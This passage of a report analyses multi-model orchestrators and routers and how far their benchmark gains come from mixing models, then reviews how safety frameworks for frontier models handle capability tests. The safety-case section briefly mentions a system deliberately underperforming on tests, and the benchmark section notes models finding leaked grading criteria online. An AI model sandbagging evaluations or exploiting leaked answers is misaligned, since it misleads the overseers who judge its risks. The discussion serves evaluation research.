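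LiveCodeBench shows the problem most clearly. Fugu-Ultra leads there by about 50 of 1,055 questions, too many to be due to chance. But the members' scores come from the testing company Vals AI, while Sakana AI fixed its own copy of the grading software, which had been rejecting valid programs that read their input in a certain way. If Vals AI's grader had the same fault, the members' scores are too low. On SciCode, Sakana AI also updated old software packages that had made correct solutions fail, and it took the members' scores from another tester, Artificial Analysis. Fugu-Ultra still scored slightly below Gemini.

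On SWE-Bench Pro, the comparison may instead be biased against Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. Both used a deliberately minimal program for editing and running code, while the member models' scores came from their own developers, who may have used more elaborate tools. If so, Fugu-Ultra's advantage could be larger than 4.5 points, and the faster Fugu's deficit could be smaller than reported.

LiveCodeBench Pro is the only benchmark in the table for which Sakana AI ran all three members itself, so Fugu-Ultra's 2.4-point lead there is probably the most trustworthy. The comparison is still between a plan of up to five steps and a single model.

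Sakana AI also didn't match the amount of computing between systems. The members ran at maximum reasoning effort, but the benchmark results don't include each system's token use or cost. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) noted that the launch announcement didn't specify the extra cost. It also reported mixed impressions from early users. The researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", with coding tests that took 30 minutes. Another user had it build a small game in 22 minutes for $7.32. Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred its game.

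### Results on longer projects

A better-matched test used AutoResearch, in which a system repeatedly edits and runs the program that trains a small language model, keeping the changes that help. Every system had the same tools and 123 experiments per run. The score measures how poorly the small model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| System | Average of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
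| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 ± 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 ± 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 ± 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 ± 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Models A, B and C are the same three frontier models, whose names Sakana AI withheld here. Fugu-Ultra led Model C by 0.0007, which is smaller than the variation between runs of either system. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take roughly 80 runs of each system, and each run lasts about 14 hours. Sakana AI describes the result as an initial demonstration that orchestration can outperform any individual frontier model. The data support this claim in the comparison with Model A but not in the comparison with Model C.

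Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead in working out the reading order of old Japanese letters whose characters lie scattered across the page, a task with no established solution. Each system wrote programs to predict the order and improved them with the same search method. On 25 pages marked by an expert, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best single model. The faster Fugu scored 0.473. Sakana AI reports one score for each system, so it is hard to tell how much repeating the search would change the ranking.

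It also tested each system on writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Fugu-Ultra's program solved all 300 test cubes in an average of 19.72 moves, and the program from one of the single models solved them all in an average of 19.76. The other two models' programs crashed. Each system made only one attempt, so this is weak evidence of how often any of them would fail.

### What the members contributed to each other's work

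Sakana AI's examples show how an orchestrator can succeed where its members fail. In one, a Humanity's Last Exam question about a situation in the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, Gemini got a starting statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A second call to Gemini, given both attempts, identified what was correct in each and produced the right answer. No router or vote between the first two answers could have done so, because both were wrong.

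In a SWE-Bench Pro task, users saw an error when they added a second login device. Opus traced the error through the server's code but did not find the cause. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 start over, which found that the fault was in the user's program, where two processes were reading input at the same time. Opus used this finding to write the fix.

In another task, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and ran a check, which passed. Opus found that the check had reached a server left over from an earlier attempt.

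These examples are selected successes, so they can't show how often such exchanges help or do harm. They also don't establish whether a different model was necessary. A fresh call to Opus, without the record of its failed search, might have found the login fault too. In the first example, the model that combined the answers had itself made one of the mistakes.

### Results with only one model in every role

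To find out, researchers can keep the orchestrator and make one model do every step. The total gain then splits into two parts:

gain over the best single model = (gain from extra steps with one model) + (further gain from mixing).

The Fugu report does not include such a test, but the papers on its two forerunners do. The table gives average scores in percent. The two columns are not comparable, because the TRINITY tests limited all models to minimal reasoning and 4,096 output tokens per call. The one-call scores in the TRINITY column come from Nielsen and colleagues, who tested the same models under the same restrictions.

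| System | Conductor, three benchmarks | TRINITY, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one call | 68.6 (GPT-5) | 64.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Best single model for each benchmark, one call | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Orchestrator with GPT-5 in every role | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| Orchestrator with the best single model for each benchmark | not tested | 69.1 |
| Orchestrator with all models | 72.9 | 70.4 |

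The Conductor gains 4.3 points over GPT-5, with 1.2 coming from extra steps and 3.1 from mixing models. TRINITY gains 6.3 points, with 1.8 coming from extra steps and 4.5 from mixing. Mixing therefore accounts for about 70% of each gain.

However, much of that share comes from knowing which model suits which benchmark, and an operator can match them by hand. On GPQA-Diamond, the Conductor scored 82.6% with GPT-5 in every role and 87.5% with all its members, but a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%. Across the benchmarks, the Conductor beat the best single model for each one by an average of 1.8 points. TRINITY beat the best one-model version of itself for each benchmark by an average of 1.4 points, but on RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions, it scored higher with Gemini in every role (43.0%) than with the mixture (40.7%).

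Xu and colleagues found similar evidence when they analysed the coordinator. Using its hidden states, a simple classifier identified which of the four benchmarks a question came from with 100% accuracy, but predicted which model the coordinator would choose with only 71% accuracy. The type of task was easy to recognise, as it was for ordinary routers.

The one-model versions may also be at a disadvantage if the orchestrator learned its plans with a mixed pool, because those plans may suit a single model less well than plans learned with that model alone.

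### How limits on the members affect the gain

Restrictions on the members can make an orchestrator look much better. On AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the Conductor scored 66.7% and GPT-5 46.7% when both were limited to little reasoning and short outputs. Without the restrictions, they scored 93.3% and 90.8%, so the Conductor's lead fell from 20 points to 2.5. In the restricted test, the Conductor's extra steps probably replaced some of the reasoning that GPT-5 would otherwise have done.

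Both papers tried to give single models a comparable budget. One version allowed a model to write five times as many tokens, but this didn't ensure that it used as much compute. On MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote an average of 221 tokens, while TRINITY's models wrote 2,853 between them.

In another version, a model revised its own answer up to five times. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 used 1,971 output tokens this way, while TRINITY used 1,999. GPT-5 scored 57.6% and TRINITY scored 61.5%, a difference of about seven problems out of 175.

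On MMLU, the Conductor also beat voting among five answers from a single model. It scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, while voting scored 91.6% at 1.7 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.3% at 1.4 cents with GPT-5. These are the best results for mixing models at matched or lower cost, but they come from older models with most of their reasoning switched off.

With the output limits removed, TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%. When TRINITY could take only two turns, it scored 82.3%, which was lower than GPT-5 alone. Allowing six turns raised its score to 86.3%.

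### The August 2026 version

Sakana AI released a new version of Fugu-Ultra in August 2026. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that it beat the June version on every benchmark the company tracks, by up to 7.9 points. The gains were particularly strong on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ProgramBench as 200 programs that a model must reproduce by observing how they respond to input.

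The update also added newer models to the pool, so the 7.9 points measure the combined effect of better members and better orchestration. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the June launch announcement, presents it as a strength of the design that the company can add or replace members when new models appear.

Sakana AI says the new version beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks. Fable 5 is not in the pool, so the comparison does not show how much the mixture gains over its best member, which may have come close to Fable 5 alone. The comparison of JiSi with Gemini 3 Pro has the same limitation.

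The Conductor produced a similar result with weaker models. After further training on randomly chosen pools of models, it could work with open models alone, and it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the restrictions on reasoning and output.

### Switching at random or in turn

A system can also switch models without an orchestrator. One model takes a step, and another continues from the same record of the task, without either needing information about the other. Because this adds no planner, reviewer or second attempt, any improvement is easier to attribute to the mixture of models.

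The team that maintains SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, had a simple coding program pick a model at random for each step (SWE-bench, 2025). The table shows how many of 50 tasks each combination of models solved.

| Models | Mixture | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32 and 33 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33 and 29 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 and 29 |
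| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 31 | 32 and 32 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 20 | 32 and 16 |

Only the first combination clearly outscored its best member, by six tasks. With only 50 tasks, that difference could be luck, especially since this was the best of five combinations, and the team warns about the small sample. Adding Gemini to the successful pair removed the gain. The last pair scored below the average of its two members, which suggests that a weak model can make mistakes that a stronger one doesn't fix in its own steps.

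Security tests gave a larger improvement. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes tests by XBOW, which sells automated security testing, in which models from two providers alternated within one run. The solve rate on a fixed set of tests rose from 25% to 40%, and soon afterwards to 55%. The number of steps was capped, so longer runs do not explain the increase. But the increase came over several months of development, so newer models or other improvements may account for some of it.

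### Better use of one model's steps

A single model can also do better when its attempts are better organized, and comparisons with model switching should account for that gain. AB-MCTS, a search method from Sakana AI, chooses after each attempt whether to start again or improve an earlier answer. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues designed it for tasks such as programming, where tests can score every attempt (*Wider or Deeper?*, 2025).

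Suppose a model has written two programs to check electricity bills. One passes 8 of 10 tests and the other 3. The search then works as follows:

1. For each option (improving the first program, improving the second, or writing a new one), it keeps a range of likely scores, based on the results so far.
2. It draws one score at random from each range and follows the option with the highest draw. The first program usually wins, but an option with few results has a wide range and sometimes wins too.
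3. The model writes the next program, the tests score it, and the search updates the ranges.

With the same number of model calls, this method outperformed both independent attempts and an older search method that fixes in advance how many versions of each answer to try. Misaki and colleagues tested it with models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The method could extend to several models by treating each one as a separate option for writing the next program. The search would then learn during the task which model was making progress, without the training that Fugu needs. Researchers would have to compare the mixture with the same search using only the best model to show that mixing helped, since independent attempts would be too weak a baseline.

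Teams of agents can solve hard problems even when they all run the same model. Google (2026) reported in August that agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, working together for hours or days, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof is more than 40 pages long and has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

### A test that would separate mixing from extra steps

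For Fugu-Ultra, such a test would compare four arrangements with the same tools, grading and budget in tokens or dollars:

- each member working alone, with further attempts or revisions until it has spent the budget
- the orchestrator with one member in every role, trained for that member and repeated for each of them
- the full mixture, with the orchestrator choosing
- the full mixture, with the same plans but a random member for each step

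The second arrangement's result minus the first's measures the value of planning and dividing the work. The third's minus the second's measures the value of mixing models, and the third's minus the fourth's measures how much the result depends on choosing the right model for each step.

On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Fugu-Ultra leads Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points. If the same system with Opus in every role scored 73.0%, mixing models would account for only 0.7 points of that lead. If it scored 69.2%, the same as Opus alone, mixing models would account for the whole lead.

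## Observations from public leaderboards and products in use

Leaderboards and products in use offer outside scoring, real budgets and real workloads, which most controlled tests lack. They rarely show how much of a result comes from mixing models, because few entrants or vendors also test the same system with a single model. In three cases, a mixture of different companies' models took first place on a public leaderboard, and a newer single model overtook it 1 to 38 days later. Vendors sell routers mainly as a way to save money, while products that merge several models' answers are meant to outperform the best single model.

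### How long mixtures stayed in the lead

In December 2025, Zoom combined GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro to answer the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (Huang, 2025) describes how the models generate, challenge and refine lines of reasoning before a final check uses the whole record to choose an answer. Nineteen days later, Huang (2025, *Zoom AI*) reported a higher score with GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.

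ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and gets two guesses at each answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The ARC Prize foundation ran this system itself on 120 puzzles that it keeps private, so this is the best outside check of the three.

The table also uses release dates and scores from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' own figures. The Gemini 3.1 Pro result comes from the news article *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

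| Mixture | Benchmark | Announced | Score | Best single model then | Overtaken by | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, with GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 10 Dec 2025 | 48.1% | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% | 1 day |
| Zoom, with GPT-5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam | 29 Dec 2025 | 53.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 53.1% | 38 days |
| Land | ARC-AGI-2 | 3 Feb 2026 | 72.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | 16 days |

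The last two figures depend on how one counts. Opus 4.6 passed Zoom by only 0.1 points, or two or three questions. The first model to pass Zoom by a wide margin was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 58.7% 66 days after Zoom's announcement. Land submitted the ARC-AGI-2 system on 15 December, 66 days before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* ranks Google's slower Deep Think mode above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google released a version of Deep Think on 12 February, so Land's lead may have lasted only nine days.

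Zoom's second system stayed first on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam for 112 days. But Zoom's list has no text-only scores for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro, which may be the only reason the lead lasted so long.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the single model that overtook Land's mixture, cost $0.96 per puzzle, compared with $38.99 for the mixture. Huang gives no costs for Zoom's system.

These short leads mostly reflect how quickly new models appeared. They are weak evidence about the value of mixing, since an operator can add the new model to the mixture. Zoom did this with GPT-5.2 and regained first place 18 days after losing it. Land expects the same design to score higher with stronger models but its lead over its best member to shrink.

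There is less evidence of this kind for software engineering. LiteLLM, which makes software for reaching many models through one connection, tested its router on 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to LiteLLM, the router solved 16 tasks for $14.34, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model, solved the same number for $19.74. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for each success rate is about 53% to 92%. Fugu's higher scores on software tasks also come from its own vendor.

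### How much mixing contributed to the ARC-AGI-2 result

Land's system collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle. GPT-5.2 writes 21 of them, Gemini 3 writes seven and Opus 4.5 writes one. The models produce some answers from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image and others by writing programs. If the early answers agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers and their reasoning, and each proposes two final answers.

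Land did not run a version in which GPT-5.2 wrote all 29 answers, so the results don't show exactly how much the other two models added. Each full run costs about $2,400, according to Land. Opus solved several puzzles that neither of the other models solved, which suggests that it contributed something. At the judging stage, a panel of three different models did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2.

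A system built on one model has made a similar gain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% when the company Poetiq added a procedure for refining answers. ARC Prize (2025) listed Poetiq's system as the top verified one of its kind. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives its cost as $30.57 per puzzle, against $77.16 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45%. Poetiq gained 23 points with one model, while Land's mixture scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is rough because gains are usually harder to make from a higher starting score, but Poetiq's result shows that a 20-point gain on this benchmark does not require several companies' models.

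Poetiq's lead was also brief. It announced its result on 20 November 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released three weeks later, scored 0.2 points higher.

The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a newer set of interactive puzzles when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The 37-point difference is about twice the lead of Land's mixture over GPT-5.2 Pro.

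Land's results also help with a quantity that few researchers have measured: how often merging produces a right answer when every member was wrong. Land ran the system on a public set of 167 test grids and published the details. At least one candidate was right on 144 grids, and the system returned a right answer on 127 of those (88%). On the other 23, every candidate was wrong, and the judges rescued one (4%) by combining parts of several flawed answers. In the notation used earlier for fusion, k is 0.88, r is 0.04 and β is 13.8%, so

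A(fusion) = 0.862 × 0.88 + 0.138 × 0.04 ≈ 76.6%.

A perfect selector would have scored 86.2%. Merging solved one grid that selection could not have, but the judges failed on 17 grids for which a right answer was available. A vote would have solved seven fewer grids than the judges did by selection alone.

### Products that aim to save money

On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced a router intended to reduce its customers' spending on AI (*Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, 2026). A small classifier estimates how complex each request is, which helps the router choose a model.

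InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. Suppose Opus completes 80 of 100 tasks for $90 and the router completes 70 for $30. The router costs $0.43 per completed task, compared with $1.13 for Opus. But Opus completes ten more tasks for an extra $60, or $6 each. That is cheap if an engineer would otherwise have to spend an hour on the problem, but expensive if the user can simply try again.

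The classifier also scores a request's ambiguity, its stakes and how much it depends on earlier messages. InfoQ notes that practitioners have asked how the stakes carry over in a long session. For example, a user might discuss deleting a database and later write only "go ahead", which looks like an easy request when read alone.

Cloudflare has also used routing on its own work. *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes how the company reduced the cost of each run of its automatic code reviewer, which had doubled. The 68% saving comes from a real workload, but it does not measure routing alone because it also includes savings from caching, which reuses work the model has already done on repeated text.

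The finance company Ramp sells a router on the same basis. Ramp promises to cut costs by 40% on average by matching each request to the cheapest model that meets the customer's needs.

LiteLLM's more detailed *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two routers with a control that mixes models at random for the same cost. At a saving of about 58%, a router that compares the meaning of requests got 82 of 90 exact answers right and clearly beat the control. A router that scores complexity with fixed rules got 71 right and did not beat the control by a statistically significant margin. Its complexity score did not predict when the cheap model would do well. Reporting only the saving would have made both routers look equally good.

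LiteLLM also had its router answer live requests alongside users' existing model. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router*, the router matched or beat that model on 88.1% of 143 responses, so it did worse on 17. Because the figure combines ties and wins, the router could be better overall, equally good or slightly worse.

### Products that aim to beat the best model

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, launched Fusion in 2026. In Fusion, several models research a question separately, each with web search. A judge model lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and a final model writes the reply from that analysis.

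In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas tested it on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. A language model graded each reply three times against about 39 criteria, with penalties for errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did the merging for every merged row below.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged | 68.3 |
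| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, merged | 67.6 |
| Two answers from Opus 4.8, merged | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, merged | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |

This test is unusually informative for a product announcement because it includes a row with two answers from Opus. Opus and GPT-5.5 together scored 7.6 points more than GPT-5.5, the better of the two. Merging two answers from Opus gives 5.5 of those points, and replacing one of the answers with one from GPT-5.5 adds the other 2.1. Mixing models therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain, compared with about 70% in the tests of trained orchestrators.

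Thomas did not test Fable 5 merged with itself. Fable would need to gain only 3.7 points to match the best mixture, and Opus gained 6.7 when merged with itself. So Fusion beat one attempt by the best single model, but might not beat that model at matched compute. Fable's content filters also blocked seven of the 100 tasks, which makes both Fable scores hard to compare with the rest.

The three cheaper models came within a point of Fable 5 at half its cost, although Opus, which is not cheap, wrote their final answer. An earlier version of the announcement shows how much such results depend on the set-up. In May, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported scores of 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.3% for Kimi K2.6. In June they scored 60.3% and 53.7%. The merged system's score barely changed, from 63.8% to 64.7%, even though a different model did the merging.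 The system's lead over its best member therefore fell from 21.8 points to 4.4, almost entirely because the single models did better.

In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third frontier model to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lowered the total from 66.0% to 65.9%, with gains on academic questions and losses on general knowledge. In June, adding it to GPT-5.5 and the newer Opus raised the total by 0.7 points.

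Fusion often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call. Thomas does not present it as a replacement for Fable 5, since DRACO contains none of the long tasks that Fable does best.

Zoom also reported a large gain on DeepSearchQA, a set of web research tasks. Its mixture of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%, compared with 59.4% and 56.6% for the two models alone. Google's research agent, which uses only one company's models, scored 66.1%, so a good part of the gain may come from organising the search better. These are laboratory results, and Huang notes that the models may still be in testing for Zoom's customer product.

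The start-up Sup AI sells an assistant that runs several models at once. According to the company's press release, the assistant chooses models for each question, weighs their answers by confidence and agreement, and tries again if they disagree too much. Sup AI's *AI ensemble that scored #1 on Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the ensemble scored 52.15%, against 44.74% for the best single model in the same run. Testing all the systems in one run is better than borrowing scores from elsewhere, but the retries give the ensemble extra attempts.

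### Selection effects

People who build a mixture that loses to its best member have little reason to submit it to a leaderboard, and the winners that appear there will include some lucky ones. If 20 teams each build a mixture exactly as good as the best single model, and only the top scorer publishes, that team will seem to have beaten the model. With a score near 50% on 2,500 independent questions, chance moves a result by about one point, and the luckiest of the 20 teams would lead by nearly two, compared with Zoom's first lead of 2.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On 120 puzzles the luckiest team would lead by about eight and a half points, so luck of this kind cannot explain Land's lead of 18.7.

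Vendors also choose which questions and rivals to include. Sup AI used 1,369 of the 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and its lead of 7.4 points is over the best model in its own run. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in the same month as Sup AI's announcement, scored 50.0% on the full set, which would reduce the lead to about two points if the two sets of questions are equally hard. Zoom runs a leaderboard that includes its own system and leaves out results from only part of the exam. Ramp's website shows a session that cost $45.62 instead of $297.85, a saving of 85%, next to its claim of an average saving of 40%.

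vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, offers its own version of fusion. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* cites OpenRouter's scores as evidence for the idea and leaves its own large quality test for later. Its copy of the score table omits the score for Opus 4.8 on its own, so readers cannot see how much Opus gained from being merged with itself.

Web search also creates a risk that models will find leaked answers. During OpenRouter's tests, the models found DRACO's grading criteria online, and Thomas had to block the pages and use only results from after the block. A mixture in which several models search separately has more chances to find leaked answers than a single model does.

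Some selection effects work against mixtures. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Over 120 puzzles, that limit allows about $83 per puzzle, roughly twice what Land's system cost, so a mixture that made many more calls would not appear. Vendors that market routers as a way to save money may never test the expensive settings at which their routers would be most accurate. A company that gets better results from a private mixture has no need to publish them.

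## What capability assessments of frontier models test

A capability assessment normally tests one model, often with tools and a scaffold (software that lets the model work through a task in steps and act on the results). The test could also include another company's model. The European Union's Code of Practice comes close to requiring this in some cases, while Anthropic's main safety policy has no clause on it.

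### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* in 2024 to show how a developer could argue that a system is too weak to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The system in it is hypothetical. The argument runs as follows:

1. **Divide the attacks.** Developers can test whether a system helps with known types of attack. For new types, they monitor how people use the system after release, and keep plans for revising the safety case and taking the system offline quickly.
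2. **Describe the risks.** Each risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of cybersecurity uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers begin with the easiest attacks, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. **Choose proxy tasks.** Nobody can test a system on real infrastructure, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
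4. **Set a threshold.** The system must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of an "apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
5. **Run the tests.** The developer makes a serious effort to draw out the system's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. If the results stay below the threshold, they support the claim that the system cannot help this attacker enough to matter.

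Suppose a set has 40 exercises. With only internet search, non-experts solve 4 on average and apprentices solve 14. Non-experts who also use the AI system solve 9. The system helps them, but not enough to match the apprentices, so it passes this test. The developer would also test the system as an automated agent, since an attacker with some technical skill could build one.

How much elicitation evaluators should do depends on the attacker. For sophisticated attackers, they should try different prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold and fine-tune the model. They should stop only when further work brings little improvement and no known method would predictably bring a large one. They can follow public leaderboards to see which methods work best.

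The template covers two reasons a test might understate what a system can do: the evaluators did not try hard enough, or the system deliberately underperformed. It gives no support for its assumption that these are the only important reasons.

### Where the template leaves out other models

The template's examples of elicitation do not include calling a second company's model. Its definition of "AI System" is simply the system under assessment.

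The template's descriptions of attackers do include other models. The non-expert has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models. But the template's example of a baseline, which measures what people can do without the new system, is people who rely solely on internet search. A developer who followed that example would leave other AI models out of the baseline, and could easily leave them out of the main test as well.

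Including them would also require the developer to decide whether the threshold applies to the total number of exercises solved or only to what the new system adds. Suppose non-experts solve 8 exercises with existing commercial models and 13 when they also have the new system. The new system still adds 5, but they are now only one exercise short of the apprentices' 14.

The template's general standard is broad enough to include mixtures, because it requires evaluators to do at least as much as an attacker could foreseeably do, and combining models is easy to foresee. The template suggests following several leaderboards, including SWE-bench, whose team has published a test in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 alternated within one task. The template recommends conservative thresholds to allow for improvements that evaluators miss, but gives no figure for how conservative they should be.

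In another early outline with a similar structure, Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a widely available system by dividing dangerous capabilities into "red lines" and showing that the system crosses none of them. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies lessons about safety cases from older industries, including nuclear power, where the UK introduced them in 1965. In those industries, a safety case covers one application in one operating environment, and engineers maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system. A language model's operating environment includes the other models that its users can call, so by this standard a developer would have to review the case as those models improve.

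### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, has much more detailed rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

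The chapter applies to models, not the systems people build from them, but developers must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software into which someone may integrate a model. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", and, as a separate entry, interactions with other models.

The most relevant clause is in the appendix on model evaluations. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and at a minimum they must:

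- match what the relevant attackers could draw out of the model
- match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools

To work out a model's expected use, a developer must look at the integrations it is planning or considering for the model. It must also look at known integrations of similar models, unless it can rule out that people will use its own model in the same way.

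Fugu, Sakana AI's orchestrator, is an integration of this kind. Its members include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have all signed the Code. If Anthropic releases a similar model and cannot rule out its use in a system like Fugu, the clause requires tests that match that use. The Code counts other AI models as tools, so the clause most naturally means that Claude should be able to call GPT and Gemini models in those tests. But the clause does not mention other companies' models, and Anthropic could argue that a similar scaffold with Claude in every role is equivalent.

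Signatories also have to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that understated the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. If a dangerous level of capability starts at 50% on some test and a model scores 40%, the developer has to justify why a ten-point margin is enough.

A change in how people use a model can require a new assessment even if the model stays the same. Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The developer must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think the explanation has been seriously undermined. The Code's examples include access to more tools and material changes in the model's integrations, so a popular new orchestrator could be enough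 to require an update. For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

One exemption, based on comparing individual models, lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A weaker model with unusual strengths could meet the first condition and still be valuable in a mixture. The second condition would exclude it only if the developer had considered that use.

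The Code also places most of the work on companies that may not control the mixture. Sakana AI is not among the listed signatories, and the chapter is aimed at providers of the underlying models. These providers must monitor their models in products they sell themselves, such as Anthropic's adviser tool. For other companies' products, they only have to document what they know about how the model fits into the system.

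### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no requirements for scaffolds, elicitation or safety margins, and no clause on testing Claude together with other companies' models.

Earlier versions were more specific. According to the policy's changelog, the 2023 version specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would improve the results. It explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version describes the arguments a developer should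 be able to make but does not specify which tests should support them.

Two of its capability thresholds bear on mixtures. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" can mean a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. That baseline excludes recent GPT models, so if a team needed both Claude and a recent GPT model to replace the specialist, GPT's help would not be subtracted. But the threshold refers to a team "using the model", so it is unclear whether a result that depends on two models would count.

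The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. The second measure would reflect the effect of a mixture used in research even if nobody had tested the mixture separately, but it is weak evidence of how much any one model contributed.

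Other companies' models appear in the policy mainly for comparison. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models create similar risks, it must explain how its models compare with theirs. The policy does not require Anthropic to consider what its models and rivals' models could do together.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new model from another company does not trigger a separate analysis, but the next regular report must include any other considerations material to the risk.

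Anthropic has made commitments outside the policy. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and it has signed the EU Code.

The table compares the three texts.

| | *Safety case template for frontier AI* | European Commission's Code | Anthropic's policy |
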